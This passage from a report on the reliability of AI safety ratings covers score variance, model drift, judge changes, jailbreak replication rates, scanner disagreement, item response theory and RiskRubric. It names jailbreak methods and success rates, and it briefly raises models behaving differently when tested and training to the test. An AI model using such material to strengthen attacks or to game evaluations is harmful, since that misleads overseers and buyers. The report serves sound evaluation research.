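Different seeds can reverse the verdict on a single prompt but are much less likely to reverse the verdict on a model's overall score, although Larsen concludes that raters using different seeds could contradict each other about a model. If the prompts vary independently, even Llama's 23.6% flip rate would usually move its overall compliance rate by less than 2 percentage points either way, because changes in one direction mostly cancel those in the other. Flips affect the score for a small category more. They were most common where it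 is unclear what counts as harmful: 89% of the 112 copyright requests had highly unstable labels, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical responses, even though the model then always picks the most likely next word. Llama gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is small rounding differences in the graphics processors. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, but for 9 of those prompts the judge didn't give all five the same label.

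Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier, because the rater is then measuring a different system. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero is enough to raise a model's average score from 67% to 75%. He recommends collecting several responses to each prompt at the normal temperature and averaging them. In another example, two responses per prompt reduce the variance by a third and six reduce it by five ninths, but more responses can never reduce it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts, and only using more prompts would reduce it.

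Kaplan calls a rerun of an unchanged model a null test because the true difference between the runs is zero. He ran one on 40 versions and configurations of two small open-weight models. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needs, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The calculated 95% margins excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Rescoring 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a more consistent judge. The null test doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, because a judge can make the same mistakes in both runs.

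His harmful-request test had only 35 questions, too few to reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points. A rater using a test of that size would probably miss an increase in a model's failure rate from 10% to 15% after an update.

### When the model or its host changes

A rater who tests a model over the internet cannot control what the developer runs. Developers update live models, sometimes from day to day, according to *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open-source tool that attacks language models automatically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 behaved very differently in early October than in mid-August, although the model names and the interface were the same. The study also found large differences between the programming interface and the chat product, although OpenAI presents them as the same or nearly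 the same model.

Sometimes a supplier withdraws the old version of a model, and nobody can then rerun the earlier tests on it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) describes a test of how readily models try to persuade users on harmful topics. While the researchers were designing the test, Google twice replaced the version of Gemini it offered and withdrew earlier ones. In categories such as physical violence, the newest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier versions.

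A rater can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version of the model, if the developer offers one, and by sending a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end of every test. If the results on that set change by more than the null test would predict, the system has probably changed.

Test settings can hide a change in the model. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B further on 6,000 medical questions, three quarters of them with subtly harmful answers, and compared it with a version trained only on correct answers. With step-by-step reasoning on, the first version gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 points less often, a difference that chance could easily explain. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A rater who retested the model only with reasoning on would have reported that the training had done no harm.

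Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and each can store its parameters at lower precision to save money or apply its own default temperature. There is little direct evidence of how much these choices change safety scores. Kaplan's results for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, but chance could explain much of that, since two runs on the same server often differed by a similar amount. Until someone measures the differences between hosts, a rater should name the host and treat a change of host as a change to the system under test.

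### When the judge or the attacks change

Developers also retire the models that raters use as judges. If the rater has kept the old responses, both the old and new judges can score them, and any difference in the score is due to the judge. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same label to 89% of about 35,000 responses, but Llama labelled 5.6% of them as full compliance and Claude labelled 8.3%. A rater who switched from Llama to Claude without checking would have reported that the tested models had become less safe.

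A rater who replaces the judge model has to compare the new judge's scores with human labels again, even if the written instructions stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues gave the instructions from StrongReject to a different model, and point out that the earlier accuracy checks then no longer apply. Preferably, the rater makes the new comparison before the old judge becomes unavailable.

New attacks have the same effect as a new judge. This invented example shows a rater that replaces its attacks every month:

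| | July's attacks | August's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model in July | 30% | not tested |
| The model in August | 29% | 16% |

Rerunning July's attacks in August shows that the model has barely changed and that August's new attacks are weaker against it. If the rater publishes only the attack success rates of 30% for July and 16% for August, the model appears to have become almost twice as resistant, because the two scores come from different tests.

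Grok 4.3's 54-point jump on CASI is unlikely to be due to chance. If CASI were a plain success rate, even a score based on only ten prompts a month would rarely move that far by chance. F5 could find out whether a change in the attacks or the scoring caused the jump by running July's attacks on the current model and scoring the responses by July's rules.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna reversed when both were given the same limit of five responses. Initially, rewriting, which rephrases a request repeatedly, succeeded on 64% of requests, and DeepInception, which hides the request in a story, succeeded on 32%. Under the shared limit, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. But the new limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from having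 fewer responses and how much from having fewer starting points. They also didn't repeat the complete experiment, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

### Do published attack rates replicate?

A rater who builds a test from published attacks usually has to write new code for them, and may not get the published results. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the papers that describe them. They had the original code for 22 of the attacks. For each attack, they matched the prompts, the target model and, where possible, the judge, then compared the new success rate with the published one.

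The new rates averaged only 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but individual rates ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and the typical error was 5.7 points. The new rate was within 5 points of the published one for 18 of the 30 attacks, and off by more than 10 for six.

| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 62.0% | 64.0% |
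| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% |

The average also makes the rebuilt attacks look more accurate than they were, because the team tried to correct low results but not high ones. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points below the published rate, a second agent tried to repair it, and the team kept the repair if it helped. Without the repairs, the average would have been between 1 and 2 points too low. This uneven treatment doesn't undermine the result for most of the attacks, but the typical error of 5.7 points describes their accuracy better than the average of 0.26.

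Access to the original code made a large difference. Fang's team rebuilt five attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% from the paper alone, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one complex attack, the code added almost 49 points. The team chose some of the five because they had shown large gains, so the average effect across all attacks is probably smaller. The details missing from the papers were mostly mundane, such as default settings, the exact format of a prompt and what to do when a call fails.

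An attack's name therefore doesn't fully specify the test. If two raters report a model's resistance to SATA-MLM, a 20-point gap may reflect only differences in their code. A higher attack success rate than the original paper's isn't necessarily a mistake. Fang and colleagues attribute their 20-point gain partly to better handling of failed attempts, which makes their version a stronger test than the original.

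### Hidden and public prompts

A rating is easiest to replicate when its prompts are public, but developers can then train their models on those prompts. Derczynski and colleagues warn that developers work to score well against known attacks without caring whether the protection extends to new ones. A model's score can then rise while its resistance to unfamiliar attacks stays the same.

Hiding the prompts makes such training harder, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the scores. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a large jailbreak study had counted harmless questions about dating apps as attacks, which they could show only because the study's prompts were public. Even when prompts are hidden from the public, a rater who tests a model on the developer's own servers sends the developer every prompt, and the developer could keep a copy.

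AILuminate's practice prompts offer a partial solution, because they come from the same pool as the hidden ones. A developer who trains on the practice prompts should do better on them than on the official test. With 12,000 prompts in each set and failure rates near 4%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about half a percentage point, if the prompts are independent. A larger gap would be a good reason to suspect training on the practice set. The absence of a gap would be weaker evidence that the developer hadn't trained on it, because such training may also improve results on the hidden prompts.

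A rater can also let an independent auditor rerun the hidden test under a confidentiality agreement. Or it can publish each set of prompts when it retires them, so that others can check old scores while the current test stays secret. If it publishes a digital fingerprint of the file beforehand, it can later prove that it hasn't altered the set. Hiding the prompts and publishing them later is probably best for ratings that buyers use to choose between models, since developers have a strong reason to train on anything public. Public prompts and code are more useful for research on whether an attack method works.

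### The record a rater must keep

A rater can investigate a changed score only with a detailed record of the earlier test. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data that others had logged were too coarse to reanalyse. They also found that published code often leaves out the calculation of the success rate. The tool that Derczynski's team built writes one line for every prompt, with its settings, the model's outputs and the judge's results. Nguyen and colleagues list what else a replication needs. Drawing on both, a rater should keep:

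- the exact version of the system under test, its host, system prompt, prompt format, temperature, reasoning setting and random seeds, with the date and time of each run
- the text, source and category of every prompt, which prompts are variations of one another, and when each entered or left the test
- the code, settings and stopping rules for each attack
- every attempt in order, with the full response, including failed calls and retries
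- the judge's version, instructions and raw output for each response, and the code that turns these into a score
- the results of null tests, and of any comparison between old and new attacks, judges or hosts.

Full responses matter most, because a rater can rescore them with a new judge but can't recover them once the model is no longer available. They may contain harmful material, so the rater may have to restrict access. A rater that keeps its prompts secret can still publish an ID number for each one, with the label each model's response received. Outsiders could then calculate the margins and make paired comparisons between models.

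## Comparing ratings from different suppliers

Two raters can agree about how safe a system is, about which of two systems is safer, or about which systems pass a given standard. A buyer needs to know which of these claims a comparison supports, because raters often agree on one and disagree on another. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings, for example, use different numbers but rank days by warmth in the same order. A fixed formula converts one reading into the other because both measure temperature. Safety ratings are harder to convert because two raters seldom measure the same thing.

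### Two tests from one laboratory

Stanford hosts both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed six models' scores on both. The table also shows the models' scores on HarmBench, the hardest of the five tests in HELM Safety.

| Model | HELM Safety | HarmBench part | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
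| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two ratings put the models in the same order, except that Gemini and Llama tie on HELM Safety. But the scores themselves differ. Grok-4, for example, scores 0.84 on HELM Safety and less than half that on AIR-Bench. If a buyer required at least 0.80, all six models would pass on HELM Safety, but only GPT-5 and Claude would pass on AIR-Bench.

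Most of the difference in level between the HELM Safety and AIR-Bench scores comes from the four easier tests in HELM Safety's average. On HarmBench alone, every model's score is within 0.09 of its AIR-Bench score, so a buyer who wants to compare the two ratings should start with the HarmBench part. The match isn't always this close, though. In the institute's 2026 index, GLM 5.1's scores on HarmBench and AIR-Bench were 0.14 apart.

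Ratings can put models in the same overall order but differ on particular harms. GPT-5 scores higher than Claude overall on AIR-Bench only because of one of the four categories, system and operational risks, where it scores 0.98 and Claude scores 0.81. Claude matches or beats GPT-5 in the other three.

### Converting one score into the other

If two models have scores on both ratings, a buyer can draw a straight line through them and use it to convert other scores. Claude and Grok-4 are good choices because they are far apart. Between them, HELM Safety rises by 0.13 and AIR-Bench by 0.50, so the slope is 0.50/0.13, or about 3.85:

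AIR-Bench = 0.90 + 3.85 × (HELM Safety − 0.97).

The other four models show how well the line works, because it doesn't use their scores.

| Model | HELM Safety | Predicted AIR-Bench | Actual AIR-Bench | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| R1 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.04 |

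The largest error is about 0.07, small compared with the 0.53 gap between the best and worst models on AIR-Bench. The line can also convert a pass mark. A mark of 0.90 on HELM Safety corresponds to 0.63 on AIR-Bench, and the same four models pass both.

The result depends on which two models define the line. GPT-5 and Claude are only 0.01 apart on HELM Safety, so rounding alone could halve the slope of a line through them or make it far steeper. That line would predict 0.51 for Grok-4, which is 0.11 too high. Gemini and Llama have the same HELM Safety score, so they can't define a usable line.

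This is a favourable case because one laboratory hosts both ratings, and both depend heavily on whether a model refuses harmful requests. The errors would probably be larger if the two raters used different attackers, judges and safeguards.

### Four scanners on the same four models

A scanner is a program that sends attack prompts to a model and automatically judges the responses. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four open-source scanners run on the same four models. The scanners were Garak, from Derczynski's team; PyRIT, from Microsoft; Giskard, from the company of the same name; and CyberSecEval, from Meta. The table gives the attack success rates for jailbreak prompts.

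| Model | Garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R (Cohere) | 73% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 39% | 7% | 10% | 45% |
| Mistral Small (Mistral AI) | 59% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 55% | 9% | 8% | 49% |

Different scanners give different rates for the same model. GPT-4o's rate is seven times as high with Garak as with Giskard. The choice of scanner also affects which models pass. A company that approved only models with a rate below 20% would approve none of the four based on Garak or CyberSecEval. It would approve three based on Giskard or PyRIT, but it would reject Command R if it used Giskard and Mistral Small if it used PyRIT.

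They agree somewhat better on the order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order):

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models. From safest to least safe, Garak's order is Llama, GPT-4o, Mistral, Command R, and PyRIT's is Llama, Command R, GPT-4o, Mistral. Command R moves by two places, GPT-4o and Mistral by one each, and Llama by none. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

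Across the six pairs of scanners, the correlation ranges from 0 (PyRIT and Giskard) to 0.8 (Garak with either Giskard or CyberSecEval) and averages 0.43. Even 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement, because two random orders of four models match at least that well one time in six. But the agreement isn't purely chance, since three of the four scanners found Llama the safest and three found Command R the least safe.

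The scanners sent different prompts and different numbers of them. Garak used 802 jailbreak prompts and Giskard only 90, so Giskard's ranking of GPT-4o and Llama depends on two prompts. The judges also made many mistakes. Brokman and colleagues checked them against more than 1,000 human labels and found that CyberSecEval's judge was wrong about 11% to 14% of the time on jailbreak prompts. The rates CyberSecEval reported for the four models span only 6 percentage points, so the judge's errors could easily account for its ranking of them.

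The Fujitsu researchers concluded that PyRIT's judge was the most reliable. That is less certain, because their results include error rates as low as 0.01%, which is too low to measure with a thousand labels. The paper may have printed some fractions as percentages. The researchers also recommended that a scanner shouldn't count as able to detect a type of vulnerability unless its judge meets a minimum accuracy on that type.

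### Independent ratings from 2025

The scanners have changed since 2024, so those results are mainly of historical interest. More recent scores come from two companies that sell safety testing. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) used Aymara's platform to write 25 prompts for each of ten safety policies, and later discarded 24 of the 250 because the judge scored them inconsistently. Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI* lists the ten best models in a test where an attacking agent tries to manipulate another agent doing everyday tasks. Each model's score is the average of its resistance to malicious prompts, protection of data, and factual accuracy.

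Here are the models that appear in at least two of the three suppliers' results:

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Aymara | Superagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | | 83 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 75.5% | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.71 | 67.4% | |
| R1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 64.9% | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | | | 86.2% | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | | | 83.1% | 77 |

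AIR-Bench and Aymara rank Gemini, Llama and R1 in the same order, a rank correlation of 1, but two random orders of three models would match one time in six. Superagent shares only two models with each of the other suppliers, and its order matches theirs in both cases. With two models, though, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so this is weak evidence of agreement.

The gaps between scores differ much more. GPT-5 and Grok-4 are 53 points apart on AIR-Bench, if its scale runs to 100, and 4 points apart on Superagent's rating. A buyer using AIR-Bench would treat Grok-4 as a serious risk, while one using Superagent's rating would treat it as nearly equal to GPT-5. Superagent also ranks Grok-4 above Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas on HELM Safety Grok-4 scores 0.13 lower than a later Claude model. Both results could be right, because HELM Safety doesn't test factual accuracy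 or data protection.

The suppliers may not have tested identical systems. Contreras tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025, but the institute's sheets list only the model's name. Stanford tested a version of Llama 4 Maverick that stores its parameters at reduced precision, while Contreras used a copy hosted by Amazon and does not state its precision. Superagent gives no exact versions or test dates.

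Some of the differences in Aymara's scores could also be chance. Llama's lead over R1 is about six of the 226 remaining prompts. Contreras found no significant difference between any two of the 20 models, although the best and worst were 34 points apart. But his statistical test compared each model's ten policy scores, so it treated the large differences between policies as noise. Models averaged 96% on misinformation and only 24% on privacy and impersonation. Since all the models answered the same prompts, the paired comparison that Miller recommends would probably have found real differences.

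### Why ratings disagree

Agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance also disagree with one another. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and measured the causes of the disagreement. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings, which have a clearer target (the probability of default).

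Berg and colleagues divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: the agencies rate different attributes. One includes lobbying, for example, and another doesn't.
- Measurement: the agencies rate the same attribute with different indicators. One judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases.
- Weight: the agencies combine the same attributes but give them different importance.

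To separate these sources of disagreement, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then used regression, a statistical method for fitting a formula to data, to estimate how much weight each agency gives each category. The estimated formulas accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the original ratings. Measurement was responsible for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

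If AI safety ratings follow the same pattern, agreeing on weights would do little to make them comparable. Agreeing on a list of harms would help more, but raters would still measure each harm differently. In the ESG study, agencies disagreed even about facts on the public record. Their assessments of whether a company's chief executive and chair are different people had a correlation of only 0.59.

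The study also found a rater effect, in which a company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with the same agency in others. This effect accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores. AI ratings could show a similar effect if a rater uses one judge for every harm and that judge gives higher scores to one developer's style of response. The sub-scores would then share the same error, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

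Grok-4's scores on two AI ratings, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, illustrate the division. HELM Safety includes BBQ's questions about social bias and XSTest's harmless requests, and AIR-Bench has no equivalent of either. Leaving those two tests out of HELM Safety removes the difference in scope. The remaining difference is in how the two ratings measure refusal of harmful requests.

| | Grok-4's score | Change | Cause |
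|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, all five tests | 0.84 | | |
| HELM Safety without BBQ and XSTest | 0.76 | −0.08 | Scope |
| AIR-Bench | 0.40 | −0.36 | Measurement |

By this calculation, measurement accounts for about four fifths of the gap. Only one category is left, so there are no weights to compare.

However, the division depends on how the analyst defines the categories. An analyst could reasonably treat HarmBench as the only counterpart of AIR-Bench and put the two easier tests of harmful requests in a separate category. Grok-4 scores 0.40 on both HarmBench and AIR-Bench, so the whole gap would then be due to scope. Berg and colleagues faced the same problem, because all the disagreement would have been due to scope if they had counted only identical indicators as the same attribute. They therefore repeated the analysis with an independent list of 26 categories and got consistent results.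 Anyone who divides up the disagreement between AI ratings should run a similar check and publish the categories.

### Anchor models

Claude and Grok-4 served as anchor models in the conversion from HELM Safety to AIR-Bench. An anchor model has to be the same system for both raters, with the same version, settings and safeguards. Open-weight models work well as anchors because a rater can keep a copy that nobody else can update or withdraw. The anchors should also cover the range of scores that buyers care about.

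Two anchors define a line but provide no way to check it. A third would reveal a serious error, and five or more would show the typical size of the errors. The raters should retest all the anchors whenever either rater changes its attacks or judge.

A straight line can also predict impossible scores near the ends of a scale. The line from HELM Safety to AIR-Bench predicts an AIR-Bench score slightly above 1 for a model with a perfect HELM Safety score, and a score below zero for a model with 0.73 on HELM Safety.

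### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, avoids impossible predictions by modelling each prompt separately. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety tests, including AIR-Bench and HarmBench. In their version, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

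Here *θ* is the model's underlying safety, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Suppose a prompt has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with *θ* = 0 responds safely 12% of the time, one with *θ* = 1 responds safely 50% of the time, and one with *θ* = 2, 88% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the first and last figures would be 38% and 62%, so the prompt would be much less useful for telling which model is safer.

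Once raters know *a* and *b* for a shared pool of prompts, they can estimate *θ* on the same scale even if they use different prompts from that pool. Plain failure rates from different prompts aren't comparable, because a rater who happened to choose harder prompts would get a higher rate for the same system.

If two raters have no prompts in common, each scale has its own zero and unit, and they need anchor models to relate them. Suppose two anchors have *θ* values of −1 and 1 on one rater's scale and 0 and 3 on the other's. The conversion is then

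*θ* on the second scale = 1.5 × *θ* on the first + 1.5,

so a model with 0 on the first scale would have 1.5 on the second.

The method fits individual safety tests well. Spagliardi and colleagues found that ranking models by *θ* gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their plain scores, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every test. The method also separates models that all have high scores. On the Anthropic Red Team test, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their *θ* values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These finer distinctions can be fragile. The researchers used 1,000 prompts from the test, so models scoring 0.999 and 0.998 differ by one failed prompt, and a single response can change their order.

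The research also suggests that raters could compare their rankings with a short shared test. The researchers chose prompts for each model in turn, picking the most informative ones based on its earlier responses. With 6 of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts chosen this way, the ranking of ten new models had a correlation of 0.91 with the full test's ranking. Six random prompts gave only 0.73, but 38 random prompts gave 0.93. Two raters who each added about 40 shared prompts to their tests could therefore check whether they rank models in the same order. They would need many more prompts to estimate failure rates precisely.

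A fixed set of prompts is better for comparing raters than a set chosen separately for each model. Outsiders can check a fixed set more easily, and two raters can compare their judges' labels on the same prompts.

### When conversion fails

Converting one supplier's rating to another's scale assumes that both ratings measure the same underlying quality. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that safety may not be a single trait, because a model can refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. They chose not to check their method by testing how well results on one safety test predicted results on another, because the tests target different harms.

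One of their six tests shows how badly a conversion could go wrong. It asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe. A more capable model would therefore tend to score as less safe, even if it refuses every harmful request. A line converting refusal scores to scores on this test might fit a few anchors by chance, but it would be useless for predicting a new model's score.

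Conversion can also fail when a model improves on something only one rater tests. If Llama 4 Maverick's BBQ score rose from 0.93 to 0.99, its HELM Safety average would rise by 0.012, and the line would predict an AIR-Bench score about 0.05 higher. But better answers to multiple-choice questions about bias give no reason to expect the model to refuse more harmful requests. The same problem arises if a developer trains a model on one rater's public prompts.

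The item values depend on the models used to estimate them. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating a prompt's difficulty as fixed. Developers may all train their next models against one well-known type of jailbreak, which would make prompts of that type easier and leave others as hard as before. A rater who kept using the old values would then misjudge the new models. The researchers also labelled every response either safe or unsafe, so their method treats a partial answer and a detailed set of instructions alike if both are labelled unsafe.

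### RiskRubric's plan for several scanners

Raters could avoid converting scores by all using the same method, as RobustBench does for image classifiers. But Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against standardising ESG ratings, because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. They also say that the existing ratings contain useful information even though they disagree.

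The Cloud Security Alliance plans a compromise for the new version of RiskRubric. The alliance will control the method, and several companies will run their own scanners. The first three are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Catteddu lists five conditions for a scanner:

- It covers the required indicators for at least one type of service, such as models or agents.
- It keeps the raw test results for audit.
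- It states which version of the method it uses.
- It discloses when a score is for a product of the company that runs the scanner, or of an affiliate.
- It produces stable scores when it tests the same system again, "within reasonable bounds".

These conditions would make scores easier to check and repeat, but they don't require a scanner to agree with other scanners or with human labels. A scanner could meet all five and still give the same wrong score every time. The minimum standard for judges that Brokman and colleagues recommended would address part of this problem. The alliance also needs to say how much variation it considers reasonable.

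It is unclear whether RiskRubric V2 has launched. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), a press release from June, gave the launch date as later in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. Parts of the scheme were available before then. Tumeryk (2026) announced a trial service that lets developers and other companies get RiskRubric assessments of their own systems. LineaEDP's *Sicurezza delle applicazioni GenAI* reports that organisations can earn a joint badge from Deloitte and the alliance if their systems reach set thresholds on Deloitte's testing platform.

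Services like these could encourage developers to shop for ratings. If a developer can pay any of three scanners for an assessment, it has a reason to choose the most lenient. Berg and colleagues note that ESG agencies avoid this problem because they are paid by investors, whereas credit-rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate. The disclosure condition, as Catteddu describes it, covers a scanner operator's own products but doesn't mention paying customers. The alliance could reduce the problem by publishing every completed score, including those a developer dislikes.

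This invented example shows why RiskRubric's planned confidence index, which counts the scanners behind a score, isn't enough:

| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 | Average | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 3 |
| Model Q | 40 | 61 | 82 | 61 | 3 |

The three scanners' scores are close together for Model P but far apart for Model Q, so a buyer should have much less confidence in Model Q's 61. An index that only counts the scanners would be the same for both models. Publishing all three scores, or at least the lowest and highest, would show how far they differ.

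A model's score may also change when another scanner rates it. If one scanner gives a model 80 and a second gives it 70, a simple average would fall from 80 to 75. Catteddu doesn't explain how RiskRubric will combine the scores, so the actual effect may differ. A model rated only by a lenient scanner could look safer than one rated by three scanners, so buyers comparing the two should look at the scanner they have in common.

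Close agreement wouldn't prove that a score is right, because the three scanners may make the same mistakes if they all use the same type of judge, as the panels of judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. Before relying on combined scores, the alliance could have all three scanners assess the same 20 systems and publish the rank correlations, the differences in score level and the judges' error rates against a shared set of human labels.

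### Rules for quoting a grade

MLCommons has rules for anyone who quotes a grade from its AILuminate benchmark. According to MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, a public statement of a grade must include:

- the system under test
- the full name and version of the benchmark
- the language of the test
- the date on which the writer retrieved the result from the official site, and a trademark notice.

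The version matters because AILuminate's reference model can change. The guidelines allow comparisons only between official results from the same benchmark, version and language. They prohibit comparing AILuminate results with those from any other organisation's benchmark. The prohibition prevents misleading tables, but it also rules out careful attempts to relate AILuminate to another rating through anchor models.

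MLCommons also prohibits publishing results from its practice tests. Developers can use these results internally if they label them as unofficial. The ban keeps companies from advertising a favourable practice result as a grade, but it also bars independent researchers from publishing a practice result that is worse than the official one.

People may combine several AILuminate results into one score, but they must cite each official result, describe how they combined them and not present the combined score as official. These are good rules for quoting any rating. A writer quoting a RiskRubric score should also say which scanners contributed to it, and a writer quoting an attack success rate should say how many tries the attacker had.

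### A procedure for two suppliers' scores

Suppose a bank is choosing between two models, and each has a score from a different rater. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim that the decision depends on. The bank may need to know which model resists data extraction better, or whether a model's failure rate is below 2%. A rank can answer only the first question.
2. Check what each rater tested: the exact version, settings, safeguards and date. If one rater tested a model with its filters and the other tested a model without them, the scores don't show which model is safer.
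3. Compare the threat models and the rules for failure, including the number of tries. A mismatch can't be fixed by adjusting the scores unless the raters have published enough detail, such as results for each number of tries.
4. Find the sub-scores closest to the claim and ignore the rest. For refusal of harmful requests, the HarmBench part of HELM Safety is more relevant than the average.
5. List all the models that both raters have scored, and check whether they rank them in the same order. With fewer than about five shared models, treat any agreement as weak evidence.
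6. If there are enough shared models, fit a line through some of them and predict the others. Use the largest error as a rough margin, and convert only scores within the range the shared models cover.
7. If the converted scores are closer together than the margin, or if the raters measure different things, test both models on the same prompts with the same judge.

As an example of the sixth and seventh steps, suppose Model X scores 0.93 on HELM Safety and Model Y scores 0.80 on AIR-Bench. The line from HELM Safety to AIR-Bench converts Model X's score to about 0.75. The difference between the models is 0.05, less than the largest error of 0.07, so the bank can't tell which is safer. If Model X scored 0.88 instead, its converted score would be about 0.55. The difference would be 0.25, more than three times the largest error, so Model Y would probably do better on AIR-Bench.

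Even a clear difference on AIR-Bench wouldn't show which model protects customer data better, because neither Stanford rating tests whether data can be extracted from the bank's own system. The bank could use the ratings to drop models that answer many harmful requests, then test the remaining two or three itself. If it used the same attack goals for every model, with its own system prompt and filters in place, the test would be more sensitive to differences between models, and the bank wouldn't have to convert scores between suppliers' scales.

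## Checking that a higher score means a safer system

A rating can give the same result every time, and agree with other suppliers' ratings, without measuring safety. For example, two raters who scored an assistant's politeness and called it safety would probably agree. A rater therefore needs to check whether the score reflects general ability, whether a system can score well by refusing every request, whether the system behaves differently when tested, and whether the tests resemble real use.

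### General ability

Developers can raise some safety scores simply by training a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was. They gave each of 26 chat models an ability score, which was a weighted combination of its results on twelve tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, with the weights chosen to best separate the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They calculated the rank correlation between ability and each safety score. In the table, a positive number means more capable models looked safer.

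| Safety test | What earns a good score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Answering without stereotypes | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text leaves the answer open | Answering without stereotypes | −0.37 |
| HarmBench under three kinds of jailbreak | Not complying with harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
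| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The average correlation between ability tests was 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with ability as a typical ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

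A test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with ability. If a more capable assistant recommends fewer wrong doses of medicine, its patients are safer. The score misleads when a developer presents it as the result of special safety work, or when the test measures something other than its label suggests. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have one. The negative correlations for jailbreaks may also partly reflect ability, because a weak model may fail to produce anything harmful even when it doesn't refuse. Weak models' scores are hard to interpret anyway, since Shaik and colleagues found that judges often label these models' muddled answers as ambiguous rather than safe or harmful.

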